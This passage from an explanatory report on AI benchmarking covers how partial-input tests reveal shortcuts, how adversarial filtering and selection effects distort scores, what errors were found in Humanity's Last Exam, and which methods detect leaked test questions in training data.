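With u = 79.4%, this gives 89.7%. Scoring by pairs removes credit for answers that were right by default, and 79.4% is still more than three times the chance level.

The partial-input results show that shortcuts existed. RoBERTa solved 33.9% of the pairs when given half of the sentence, but only 25%, the chance level, once the word-association items were removed. Its score of 40.4% with the candidates removed from the sentence is harder to interpret. A person who reads "doesn't fit into because it is too large" and has to choose between a trophy and a suitcase could probably work out the answer, although Elazar and colleagues regard these sentences as nonsense. Some of RoBERTa's success here may come from the common sense that Levesque wanted to test.

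### How much of the Winograd jump was real?

The gain in resolving pronouns was largely real, since it remained after evaluators removed the word-association items and scored by pairs. Practice on similar sentences explains part of it. Elazar and colleagues also tested models without any such practice, by asking them to fill in the missing word in sentences like "because the trophy is too …". On the Winograd sentences that fitted this format, the best model solved 57.6% of the pairs. On WinoGrande no model exceeded 25%, which Elazar and colleagues took as evidence that the models had little or no common sense. But WinoGrande's makers had filtered out sentences that were easy for RoBERTa, which partly explains the poor results.

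Success at resolving pronouns was much weaker evidence of common sense in general. Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom helped create the challenge, conclude that it was easy to grade but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. They had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to use it too. The sentences also covered a narrow range of common sense, with almost nothing about ethical choices or what one person knows of another's beliefs. In 2022 they still saw language models give nonsensical answers to simple questions about the physical world.

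The 2019 jump turned out to be an early sign of broad progress. The systems behind it improved by learning from very large amounts of text, and the same approach has since led to models that solve research-level mathematics problems. But nobody could have established from 273 sentences that the progress was broad, and RoBERTa itself was far from a general reasoner.

High scores on this type of question can still be fragile. *WinoWhat* (2025) reworded WinoGrande sentences while keeping their meaning, and language models from several families made more mistakes on the reworded sentences. The researchers found very little memorisation of the originals, so memorisation does not explain the extra mistakes. Some models may rely on the sentences' familiar form, though awkward rewording could also contribute.

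### Answering from the options alone

Evaluators now apply partial-input tests to the benchmarks that companies cite when they release models. For multiple-choice questions, they hide the question and show only the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone and tested it on items it had not seen.

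| Benchmark | Score from options alone | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 41% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, so guessing succeeds less often, yet it was easier to answer from the options alone. This is possibly because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the added wrong options, which may differ in style from the human-written answers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found a related problem in inference data where language models, instead of crowd workers, wrote the hypotheses. Classifiers could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, much as they could with human-written hypotheses.

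These figures show how well a model can answer from the options alone after being trained to do so. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro this way with the training and 23% without it. The gap matters because developers do not normally train models to answer without the questions.

A model can also answer correctly from the options alone without using a shortcut. Balepur and colleagues, who distinguish superficial clues from legitimate inference, found that models given the full question did much better on items they could also answer from the options alone. But their accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower on items with superficial clues than on other items. An evaluator who counted every item solvable from the options as flawed would overstate how much shortcuts inflate scores.

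*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested whether reasoning before answering helps models exploit the answer options. Across 36 combinations of models and benchmarks, reasoning raised accuracy in 27 when models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. If the gains came mainly from exploiting the options, the two counts should have been similar, so most of the benefit of reasoning on these tests probably has another source.

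As a remedy, Chandak and colleagues propose leaving out the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and another model compares it with the reference answer. On a set of mathematics problems, this method agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the written answers, while multiple-choice scores were much too high. Several models also changed rank.

### Answering image questions without the image

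In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. The models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy and often described images they had not been given. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

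GPT-5.1's accuracy was markedly lower when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they silently removed the image. An evaluator who asks for a guess will therefore find fewer flawed questions.

Guessing can inflate the 70% to 80% figure. The figure is the score without images divided by the score with them, and correct guesses count towards both. If every question had five options, a model that scored 80% with the images would score 20% without them by pure guessing. The ratio would then be 25% even if the test had no shortcuts. Guessing also affects the count in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which found 2,190 of 4,751 image questions that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. On a yes-or-no question, at least one of five independent guessers would be right 97% of the time.

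Testing a model repeatedly without the images helps to separate lucky guesses from shortcuts. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual tasks, a model without the images passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. This suggests that the benchmark has few text shortcuts. Another benchmark, described in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), also passes the test of removing the images. Without them, six openly available models lost between 34 and 61 points on its basic questions.

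Evaluators can also find out which part of a question gives the answer away. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests models on each question in full, without the question text, without the image, and with only the answer options. If a model succeeds with only the options, they probably contain the clue. If it also needs the question text, but not the image, it may be using ordinary knowledge of the subject.

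Training a model on a benchmark's questions helps to distinguish general knowledge from patterns peculiar to that benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends that designers train a model on the text of some of their questions and test it on the others, without images. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding built from templates, this training raised a model's score by 17.9 points, so the questions contained patterns that a model could learn. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems, the model gained little from the training, although GPT-4o had answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images, probably with the help of general knowledge. VSI-Bench's designers removed questions with strong patterns, and a trained model's score without images fell from 44.7% to 32.0%.

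### Does the model use the shortcut?

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful partial-input test shows that a clue exists, but not that models use it. A model that can answer without the question may still read the question when it has one. The study concerns models that judge where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. It moves one clue in the record of the attempt without moving the error, so any change in the model's verdict must come from the clue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) similarly uses altered questions to test whether models that receive the whole input ignore part of it.

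A partial-input model's poor performance doesn't rule out shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed this with an artificial version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. A model that sees both sentences can use the code words to get every answer right without understanding either sentence, but testing a model on one sentence alone would not reveal this shortcut.

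They found a milder case in the real dataset. A model that saw only the hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding one word from the premise, its last noun, raised the score to 74.6%. With that word, the model solved 15% of the items that had counted as hard. In one of them, the hypothesis was that a boy was crying and the extra word was "camera". People in the training captions tended to smile at cameras, so the model could choose "contradiction" without reading the rest of the premise.

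A weak search can also miss shortcuts that a stronger one finds. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up part of an older sentence-completion benchmark, and its makers had checked that models did worse on it when they saw only the options. Chandak and colleagues then trained a model on the options alone, and it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original. Contrast sets can miss shortcuts too. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that these sets can show that a model fails to grasp a task but can never confirm that it succeeds, because nobody can write every possible edit.

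The most important test of a jump is to disable the suspected shortcut and rerun both the old and new models. In the earlier example, where the score jumped from 60% to 80%, the right option might usually be the longest. The evaluator can then rewrite the options to be equally long. If the old model stays at 60% and the new one falls to 65%, the shortcut accounts for about 15 of the 20 points.

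## Do adversarially filtered test sets prevent false breakthroughs?

Test makers can try to remove shortcuts before release. In adversarial filtering, they run chosen models on the candidate questions and drop those the models already answer correctly, or replace wrong options that the models easily reject. Shortcuts that those models could find should then no longer earn points. Researchers have used the method since 2018, but models reached high scores on the first test built with it within a few months.

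### SWAG and HellaSwag

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method with 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. In one, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and the right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The right endings came from real video captions. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each question, and the filter chose among them as follows:

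1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test part, find generated endings that the classifier rates below the real one, and replace some of them with endings that it rates higher.
4. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four simple models that used only stylistic features, such as the length of an ending and the words in it. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. After crowd workers removed unsuitable endings, people scored 88% on the finished test and the best model scored about 59%.

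BERT then scored 86.7%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated this jump by training and testing BERT on reduced versions of the questions.

| What BERT saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full question | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words of each shuffled | 60.4% |
| Expected from guessing | 25% |

A model given neither the situation nor the order of the words can hardly be working out what happens next, so BERT had apparently learned to recognise the style of machine-written endings. When the researchers reran the filter on SWAG's kind of endings with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%. With endings written by GPT, a stronger language model, it fell below 30%. SWAG's original classifiers had been too weak to detect the machine-written style, but a better classifier alone would not have fixed the test, because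 there were too few convincing endings to choose from.

For HellaSwag, the researchers used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them, and added longer passages from how-to articles. BERT scored 47.3% and people 95.6%. A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which suggests that much of what it had learned applied only to SWAG. That comparison is a little unfair to BERT, since the filter selected wrong endings that BERT mistook for correct ones. But an older model that had no part in the filtering also scored lower on HellaSwag, at 33% compared with 59% on SWAG.

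HellaSwag, an older sentence-completion benchmark, did not stay free of clues either. Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 87% on it when given only the answer options. A filter can remove only the clues that its own models detect, and later models detect more.

### The AFLite algorithm

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, developed a cheaper filter called AFLite, which removes whole questions instead of replacing options. They wanted a larger and harder version of the original Winograd challenge. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 fill-in-the-blank problems, of which 53,000 passed a check by other workers. The filter then worked like this:

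1. Train RoBERTa briefly on 6,000 of the problems and discard them. Use it to convert each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Pick 10,000 problems at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict the right option from the embedding. Let it predict the answers to all the problems left out. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
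3. Score each problem by how predictable it is:

   score = correct predictions / all predictions made while the problem was left out

4. Remove the 500 problems with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 0.75.
5. Start again from step 2 with what remains, and stop when a round removes fewer than 500 problems or fewer than 10,000 are left.

In the first round, each problem is left out of about 50 of the 64 training sets, so its score is based on about 50 predictions. The process left 12,282 problems, which implies more than 60 rounds.

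In one pair that AFLite removed, a monkey loves some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. The task is to say which toys "them" refers to. A model can answer by matching the positive word with the toys the monkey loves, which Sakaguchi and colleagues count as a shortcut. This is debatable, since knowing that animals play with what excites them is also common sense.

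RoBERTa scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, the filtered test set, well below the 94.0% that people scored and its own 90.1% on the original Winograd sentences. Given only the words around the blank, it scored 50.0%, which is chance, so the filter had stopped simple word association from working.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test after training on all 40,938 available problems, including those that AFLite had removed from the test. It reached 74.7% when trained on 10,234 unfiltered problems, but did no better than chance when trained on 9,248 filtered ones. Because these two training sets are similar in size, RoBERTa must have learned something from the removed problems that also works on the filtered test. This could be knowledge about the world or a pattern too complex for linear classifiers to detect, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

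Researchers can measure the effect of filtering more directly on existing datasets. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applied AFLite to SNLI and reported that accuracy typically fell by 15 to 35 points. RoBERTa's accuracy fell about 30 points, to 62.6%.

WinoGrande has held up better than SWAG did. *WinoWhat* lists later scores of 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4, both still below the human score of 94%.

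### Writing questions against a model

People can also write questions with a model in the loop. The writer sees at once whether the model answered correctly and has an incentive to submit questions it gets wrong. Adversarial NLI, a natural language inference dataset, was collected in three such rounds. The writers targeted BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the other two, and before each new round the researchers retrained the model on the questions collected so far. Dynabench is a platform for collecting questions this way continuously, so that a test can get harder as models improve.

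In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested a range of models on Adversarial NLI after training them on ordinary inference data. About half of the models scored at chance on the first round, and nearly all did on the second and third, except the largest DeBERTa models. In those later rounds, RoBERTa scored clearly below chance because the people writing the questions had been looking for ones it got wrong.

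Phang and colleagues also cite studies in which training on adversarial questions made models better at other adversarial questions but worse on data from other sources. This may mean that adversarial questions have their own peculiarities, though models trained on many successive rounds did better.

### The selection effect

RoBERTa's result is an example of a selection effect. Suppose models A and B each answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 300 of those are the same questions. The makers of a test keep only the 600 questions that A failed. A scores 0% on this test, while B scores 17% because it answered 100 of the 600 correctly. If B came out a few months after A, its score would look like a breakthrough on a test that the previous generation failed, even though the two models are equally able. If the makers had filtered with B instead, A would score 17% and B would score 0%.

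In general, if a and b are the shares of the original questions that A and B solve, and c is the share that both solve, then

B's score after filtering = (b − c) / (1 − a)

The effect depends on how many of the same questions both models solved. If they had solved the same 400, B would also score 0%. If their successes were unrelated, both would have solved about 160 of the same questions, and B would still score 40%, 40 points ahead of an equally able model.

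Filtering also makes real gains look larger. A model that solves the 400 questions A solved and 200 others scores 20 points higher than A on the original test, but 33 points higher on the filtered one, where A scores 0%.

Even the model used as the filter can appear to improve. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, a model always solves 300, never solves 500, and solves the other 200 on half of its attempts. The test makers run it once and keep the 600 questions it fails, about 100 of them through bad luck. On a second run, the model will solve about half of those 100, which raises its score on the filtered test from 0% to about 8% without any change in its ability.

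Phang and colleagues measured how large such distortions are. They filtered four datasets with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter, and tested all 18 on every filtered set. Nearly every model dropped several places when tested on questions it had helped to filter, except the weakest models, which had no lower rank to fall to. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. On MultiNLI, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and chance is 33%. When scores are this close together, a few questions can change the ranking, so some of the reshuffling is probably noise rather than bias against particular models.

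Despite the disadvantage, a model used to filter a test can still score highest on it. BERT did so on HellaSwag, and RoBERTa did so on WinoGrande. Both were among the most capable models of their time, and their lead over the others was evidently larger than the disadvantage. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, which takes more resources but spreads the disadvantage among them. They also advise against judging a test's difficulty by the scores of the model that filtered it.

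### Difficult questions and bad questions

A model can fail a question because it is difficult or because the reference answer is wrong, and an adversarial filter keeps the question in either case. SNLI and MultiNLI include labels from five people for each test item. Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the filter, the less these annotators agreed on the items that remained, whereas they had agreed closely on the items removed in the first round. The remaining items may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and we cannot tell which from the agreement figures.

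HellaSwag had this problem with its questions based on video captions. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on these questions, but people scored only 60%, because many of the "wrong" endings were reasonable. HellaSwag used crowd workers to identify the realistic wrong endings and replaced them. People's accuracy rose to 94%, and BERT's final score on this part of the test was 51.7%. Much of the difficulty the filter had created was therefore spurious, and only the human check revealed this.

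Filtering damaged the design of WinoGrande's questions. Winograd schemas come in pairs so that crude rules can't solve them, but AFLite often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues report that slightly more than half of the filtered questions have lost their partner, and that many don't meet the criteria for a Winograd schema. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share without a partner at about a third.

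Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that adversarial tests guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities that a benchmark is supposed to measure. For instance, if an arithmetic test were filtered with a model that adds well, it would lose most of its addition problems. The test would then be a poor measure of how often a model gets ordinary sums right, and a later model could become worse at addition with almost no drop in its score.

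Defenders of filtering can reply that an unfiltered test on which every model scores 95% cannot be used to tell models apart either. Phang and colleagues still consider adversarial tests a viable way to make benchmarks harder, provided that the questions cover the task well. They add that contested items can be useful if a model has to predict the distribution of people's judgements instead of matching the majority label. A filtered test may be quite good at showing that a model has gained an ability, but it is much worse at showing how large the improvement is.

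### Screening for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent test built in this way. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions at the edge of their fields. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, tried each question first, and only those they failed went to human reviewers. Of over 70,000 attempts to write a question the models would fail, about 13,000 succeeded. The finished benchmark has 2,500 questions.

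In the first results, GPT-4o scored about 3% and o1 just under 10%. Phan and colleagues warn that these scores were low partly by design. They explain that the models scored above zero because their answers vary from run to run, as with model A's second attempt above.

Scores then rose quickly. When the benchmark appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, GPT-5's score was 25.3% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's was 38.3% (University of Sydney, 2026). Later that year, Claude Fable 5 ranked first in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* with 55.5%.

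The selection effect probably explains little of this rise. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of similar ability to the screening models, was released after the questions had been collected and played no part in the screening. It also scored just under 10% on the text questions, when a large selection effect should have let it do much better than the screening models. A question that several different models have failed is likely to be hard for most others of the same generation. Screening also doesn't explain the 17-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Fable 5, because neither existed when it took place, though different set-ups may account for part of that gap. Leaked questions could also have contributed to the rise.

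### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Screening had the more serious side effect of concentrating mistakes. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem appears to fail, so the question passes the screen however easy it is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answers and that the models solve 80% of the other 950. Then 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones survive, and the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. These figures are illustrative, but about four in five attempts to submit a question to HLE did fail the screen. Human review could have caught many of the errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

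The 29% in that headline comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools. It compared HLE's text-only chemistry and biology answers with the published literature. HLE's developers later ran their own audits, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, passing 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The last two groups make up almost three quarters of the questions, but not all of these were necessarily faulty. Some revisions only improved the explanation that accompanies an answer, which has no effect on scores, and many of the uncertain questions lay outside the team's expertise.

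Their test results allow a better estimate of the share of text questions they changed. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%, on questions whose wording or answer they had changed, and by 10 points on all text questions. Since the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the total. Results for the other models imply shares between 24% and 29%.

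The same figures imply that GPT-5.2 solved only about 40% of the unchanged questions, compared with 52.5% of the repaired ones. This gap would appear if many of the repaired questions were fairly easy and had passed the screen only because of their errors. Another possible reason is that Zhai and colleagues used models to help find and repair faulty questions, which may have tilted the new answers towards those that models tend to give.

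Two audits of the physics questions reached very different results. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a wrong or unphysical reference answer in 16 of 99 questions, while Ansari and colleagues excluded 86 of 202 as faulty.

| Audit | Questions covered | Share judged faulty or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | General sample | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | about 18% |
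| FutureHouse, reported by The Decoder | Text-only biology and chemistry | 29% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | 16% |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 physics questions | 43% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All text questions | about 26% (estimated from scores) |

Ansari and colleagues checked only questions that a model had failed, so they may have missed errors in the rest, which would make their 43% too low. Their standard for a fault was probably broader, since they excluded flawed questions as well as wrong answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* also covered only multi-step problems with exact answers, and its researchers later dropped 11 more questions, some because they were ill-posed.

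If 15% to 25% of HLE's questions are faulty and a capable model gets no credit on them, the highest attainable score would be about 75% to 85%. Claude Fable 5's 55.5% would then be 65% to 74% of that maximum, so HLE would be closer to saturation than it appears from the raw score. The errors also make gains look smaller, as they did on FrontierMath, while screening the questions made the starting point look lower.

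In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index of model capabilities with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

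## How can leaked test questions be detected?

Once a test such as Humanity's Last Exam is public, copies of its questions can end up in the training data of later models, even if the questions were screened against existing ones. How well anyone can detect this depends mainly on their access to the model and its training data. Developers can search their own training data, while outsiders usually have to work from the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, or only from its answers.

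### Searching the training data

The standard search looks for shared runs of words. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, applied it to OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers published all the training data. They cut each text into every possible run of 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculated

overlap = runs that also occur in the training data / all runs in the text

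One study treated a text as new to the model only if its overlap with the training data was below 20%. An earlier benchmark of detection methods set the limit at 80%, so a text could count as new even if most of its wording was in the training data.

A high overlap shows that the training data contained much of the same text as the test, but not that they contained the answers. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages. A search for overlapping text flags SQuAD in any training data that include Wikipedia, even if none of its questions leaked.

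Exact matching can miss a copy after a small change in wording. A 25-word question contains 13 runs of 13 consecutive words, all of which include the thirteenth word, so changing that word removes every match. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that exact matching can also miss fragments of solutions and online discussions. It is particularly poor at finding semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model to solve it.

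Similarity search can find some training items that are equivalent to test questions. It converts every training item and test question into an embedding and retrieves the training items closest to each question. Someone then has to judge whether a close item is equivalent to the question or a different problem on the same topic. A loose similarity cut-off produces many false alarms, and a strict one misses equivalents that look very different.

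Some benchmark makers add a "canary string" to their files, a long random code that should appear nowhere else. Developers can then remove every document that contains it from their training data. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, the code was almost certainly in its training data, because it is too long and random to guess. But the code may have come from a web page that quotes it without the questions. The method also misses any copy of the questions that doesn't include the code.

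People without access to a model's training data sometimes search the web for test questions instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked up 513 MMLU questions and retrieved five short excerpts for each. They flagged the 13.8% of questions for which the excerpts contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. However, a page on the web may never have entered a model's training data, and five short excerpts per question will miss many relevant pages.

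### Using the model's probabilities

Membership inference tries to establish from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the texts it learns from, so a text that it predicts unusually well may be one of them. But models also predict simple or formulaic texts well without having seen them. Min-K% Prob, a method from 2023, therefore considers only the tokens that the model found least probable, for example the lowest 20%:

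score = average of log p(token | preceding text) over the k% least probable tokens

A text that was not in the model's training data usually contains a few tokens that the model assigns a low probability, such as an unexpected name or number, and these lower the text's score. If even these tokens were fairly probable, the model may have been trained on the text.

Shi and colleagues tested 18 membership methods on OLMo 2. They matched seen and unseen texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality, so that a method could not succeed just by telling old texts from new ones. They measured each method's AUC, the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen seen text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best methods averaged 0.68, and Min-K% averaged 0.66. According to *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025),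 one reason for such weak results is that models usually go through their training data only once.

The methods did much better on curated mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the eight most effective averaged 0.88, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 on web pages, code and chat data. Web pages about mathematics were no easier to detect than other pages, so the subject does not explain the difference. Membership inference may therefore work better on some benchmarks than the overall average suggests.

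Detection also depends heavily on the comparison texts. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the seen and unseen texts, some AUCs rose and others fell, by up to 0.42. An evaluator who compares an old benchmark with newly written questions may therefore be measuring differences in style.

### Adding up weak signals

Weak signals from single questions can add up over a whole benchmark. LLM Dataset Inference combines several scores that estimate whether a text was in the model's training data, then tests whether a suspect set of questions scores higher than a reference set the model was not trained on. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) found that 28 of the method's 32 verdicts were correct on samples from large text collections.

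The method did worse on benchmarks. For three sizes of OLMo 2, it flagged the published training questions of GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, but not their test questions. Only GSM8K's training questions were in the models' training data, so flagging MMLU and DROP produced six false alarms across the three models. A program that flagged every training set without looking at the model would have got the same results. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's training and test questions differ in difficulty or style, and that the method detects this difference.

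They also tested CoDeC, which measures how well a model predicts a question with and without another question from the same benchmark placed before it. The extra question normally helps, but it tends to help less, or to hurt, if the model was trained on the benchmark. CoDeC's score is the share of questions that the model predicts worse with the extra one. On the text collections, CoDeC flagged both the seen and the unseen samples every time. A third method generates its own reference texts because a benchmark contains too little material to supply them.

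Across 25 models, the three methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%), compared with about 50% for random guessing. Zarzecki and colleagues still recommend CoDeC for comparing many models on one benchmark and identifying those that look unusual. An evaluator could use it this way to compare the old and new models behind a jump in scores.

### What a negative result means

A detector that finds nothing may just be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest leak that a test is likely to catch:

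smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m)

In this formula, m is the number of questions, and e is the difference between the average detector scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations. The formula assumes a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching the leak. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an e of about 0.66, and an AUC of 0.88 corresponds to an e of about 1.66.

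| Questions in the test | Smallest detectable share, AUC 0.68 | Smallest detectable share, AUC 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69% | 27% |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 27% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 2% |

In tests by Shi and colleagues, the best method averaged an AUC of 0.68. Even a detector that good would often miss a leak of 40 questions from GPQA Diamond. These figures are rough and assume a perfect set of unseen questions for comparison. Shihab and colleagues found in their experiments that the formula was unreliable for the small sample sizes it often produces. They recommend simulating the actual test beforehand to find out which leaks it could catch.

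### The order test

Oren and colleagues devised a test with a known rate of false alarms. It relies on the order in which a benchmark's makers published the questions. In many benchmarks this order carries no information, a property called exchangeability. A model that has never seen the file then has no reason to assign a higher probability to the published order than to any other. A model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The basic test has three steps:

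1. Join the questions in their published order into one long text and compute the probability that the model assigns to it.
2. Shuffle the questions, compute the probability again, and repeat this, for example, 99 times.
3. Count the shuffles that the model found more probable than the published order, and calculate

   p = (shuffles with a higher probability + 1) / (all shuffles + 1)

If the published order beats all 99 shuffles, p is 1/100, or 0.01. For a clean model, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to come first, so the published order would come first by luck once in 100 tests. If four shuffles beat the published order, p is 0.05.

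The basic test needs very many shuffles to produce a very small p. It also fails if a few shuffles happen to score well for some other reason, such as putting similar questions side by side. A second version therefore divides the benchmark into, say, 50 groups of neighbouring questions and shuffles only within each group. For every group it computes

difference = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders

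If the model was not trained on the test questions, these differences average about zero. A t-test, a standard check on averages, shows whether their average is higher than chance would explain.

Oren and colleagues measured how large a leak the test can detect by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions each. The test missed all three sets that appeared only once (p between 0.16 and 0.48) but detected those that appeared ten times or more (p below one in ten billion). In further experiments, about four copies were enough for detection.

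Oren and colleagues applied the test to four public models and eight benchmarks. The smallest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If none of the benchmarks had leaked, the chance of at least one p-value this low in about 30 tests would be about 3%, and they advise caution about this result. They found no sign of widespread word-for-word leaks, but the models date from 2023 or earlier.

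The test gives false alarms when the published order of the questions carries information. In 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files, it flagged at least one of two models that could not have been trained on the benchmark. One was older than MMLU, and the other was trained only on medical literature. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) flagged several models with 7 billion parameters on multilingual benchmarks, including XQuAD. XQuAD has several questions about each passage, and if its file keeps them together, even a model that was not trained on it might assign that order a higher probability.

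A positive result on a properly shuffled benchmark is strong evidence that the model saw the file, though it doesn't show how much that raised the model's score. The test also misses reworded questions and copies with the questions in a different order. Makers of new benchmarks could help by shuffling their questions before publication and saying so.

### Testing with answers alone

For many commercial models, outsiders can see only the text of the answers, but they can still check for a leak by giving the model the opening of a test question and asking it to continue. A short or predictable continuation proves little, but a long, exact one is very strong evidence of a leak, especially if it repeats an error from the original, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's did with HumanEval.

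A model's failure to recite a test question is even weaker evidence that the question wasn't in its training data. Shi and colleagues tried a version of this method on texts known to be in OLMo 2's training data, and its AUC was 0.49, about chance. A model can learn from a text, or even remember the answer to a question, without being able to reproduce the wording.

Another approach is to hide part of a question. Reddy and Karmakar showed six models each MMLU question with its correct answer marked and one wrong option hidden, and asked them to write the missing option. Since a wrong option could be almost anything, an exact reproduction suggests that the model has seen the question. The models reproduced the option exactly 14% of the time on average. In a second task, they correctly filled in a word missing from the question 47% of the time.

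The study counted a question as contaminated if the model reproduced the missing word or at least half of the words in the missing option. By that standard, 72.5% of the questions were contaminated, compared with 13.8% in the web search. The higher figure is surely inflated, because a capable model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. It can also guess some missing options. If the other three are "increases", "decreases" and "stays the same", the fourth may well be "cannot be determined". The study did not run the same tasks on unpublished questions, which would have shown how often models succeed by guessing.

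DeepSeek-R1's results look like a technical fault. It never reproduced an option or a word exactly, yet it reached the 50% overlap on 77% of the options, far more often than any other model. This would happen if the grading program counted R1's long reasoning as part of its answer, since a long text rarely matches an option exactly but often contains half of its words. Reddy and Karmakar instead interpret the pattern as a distinctive kind of memory.

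### Comparing scores on rewritten questions

Evaluators can also rewrite the questions and see whether the score falls. When Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions, the average accuracy of the six models tested fell by 5 points. It fell by 7 points when the new wording described key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. That version may simply be harder, because the model first has to work out what the question is about. GPT-4o's own score rose by 9 points on the plain rewording, but with only 100 questions, a change of this size in one model's score could easily be due to chance.

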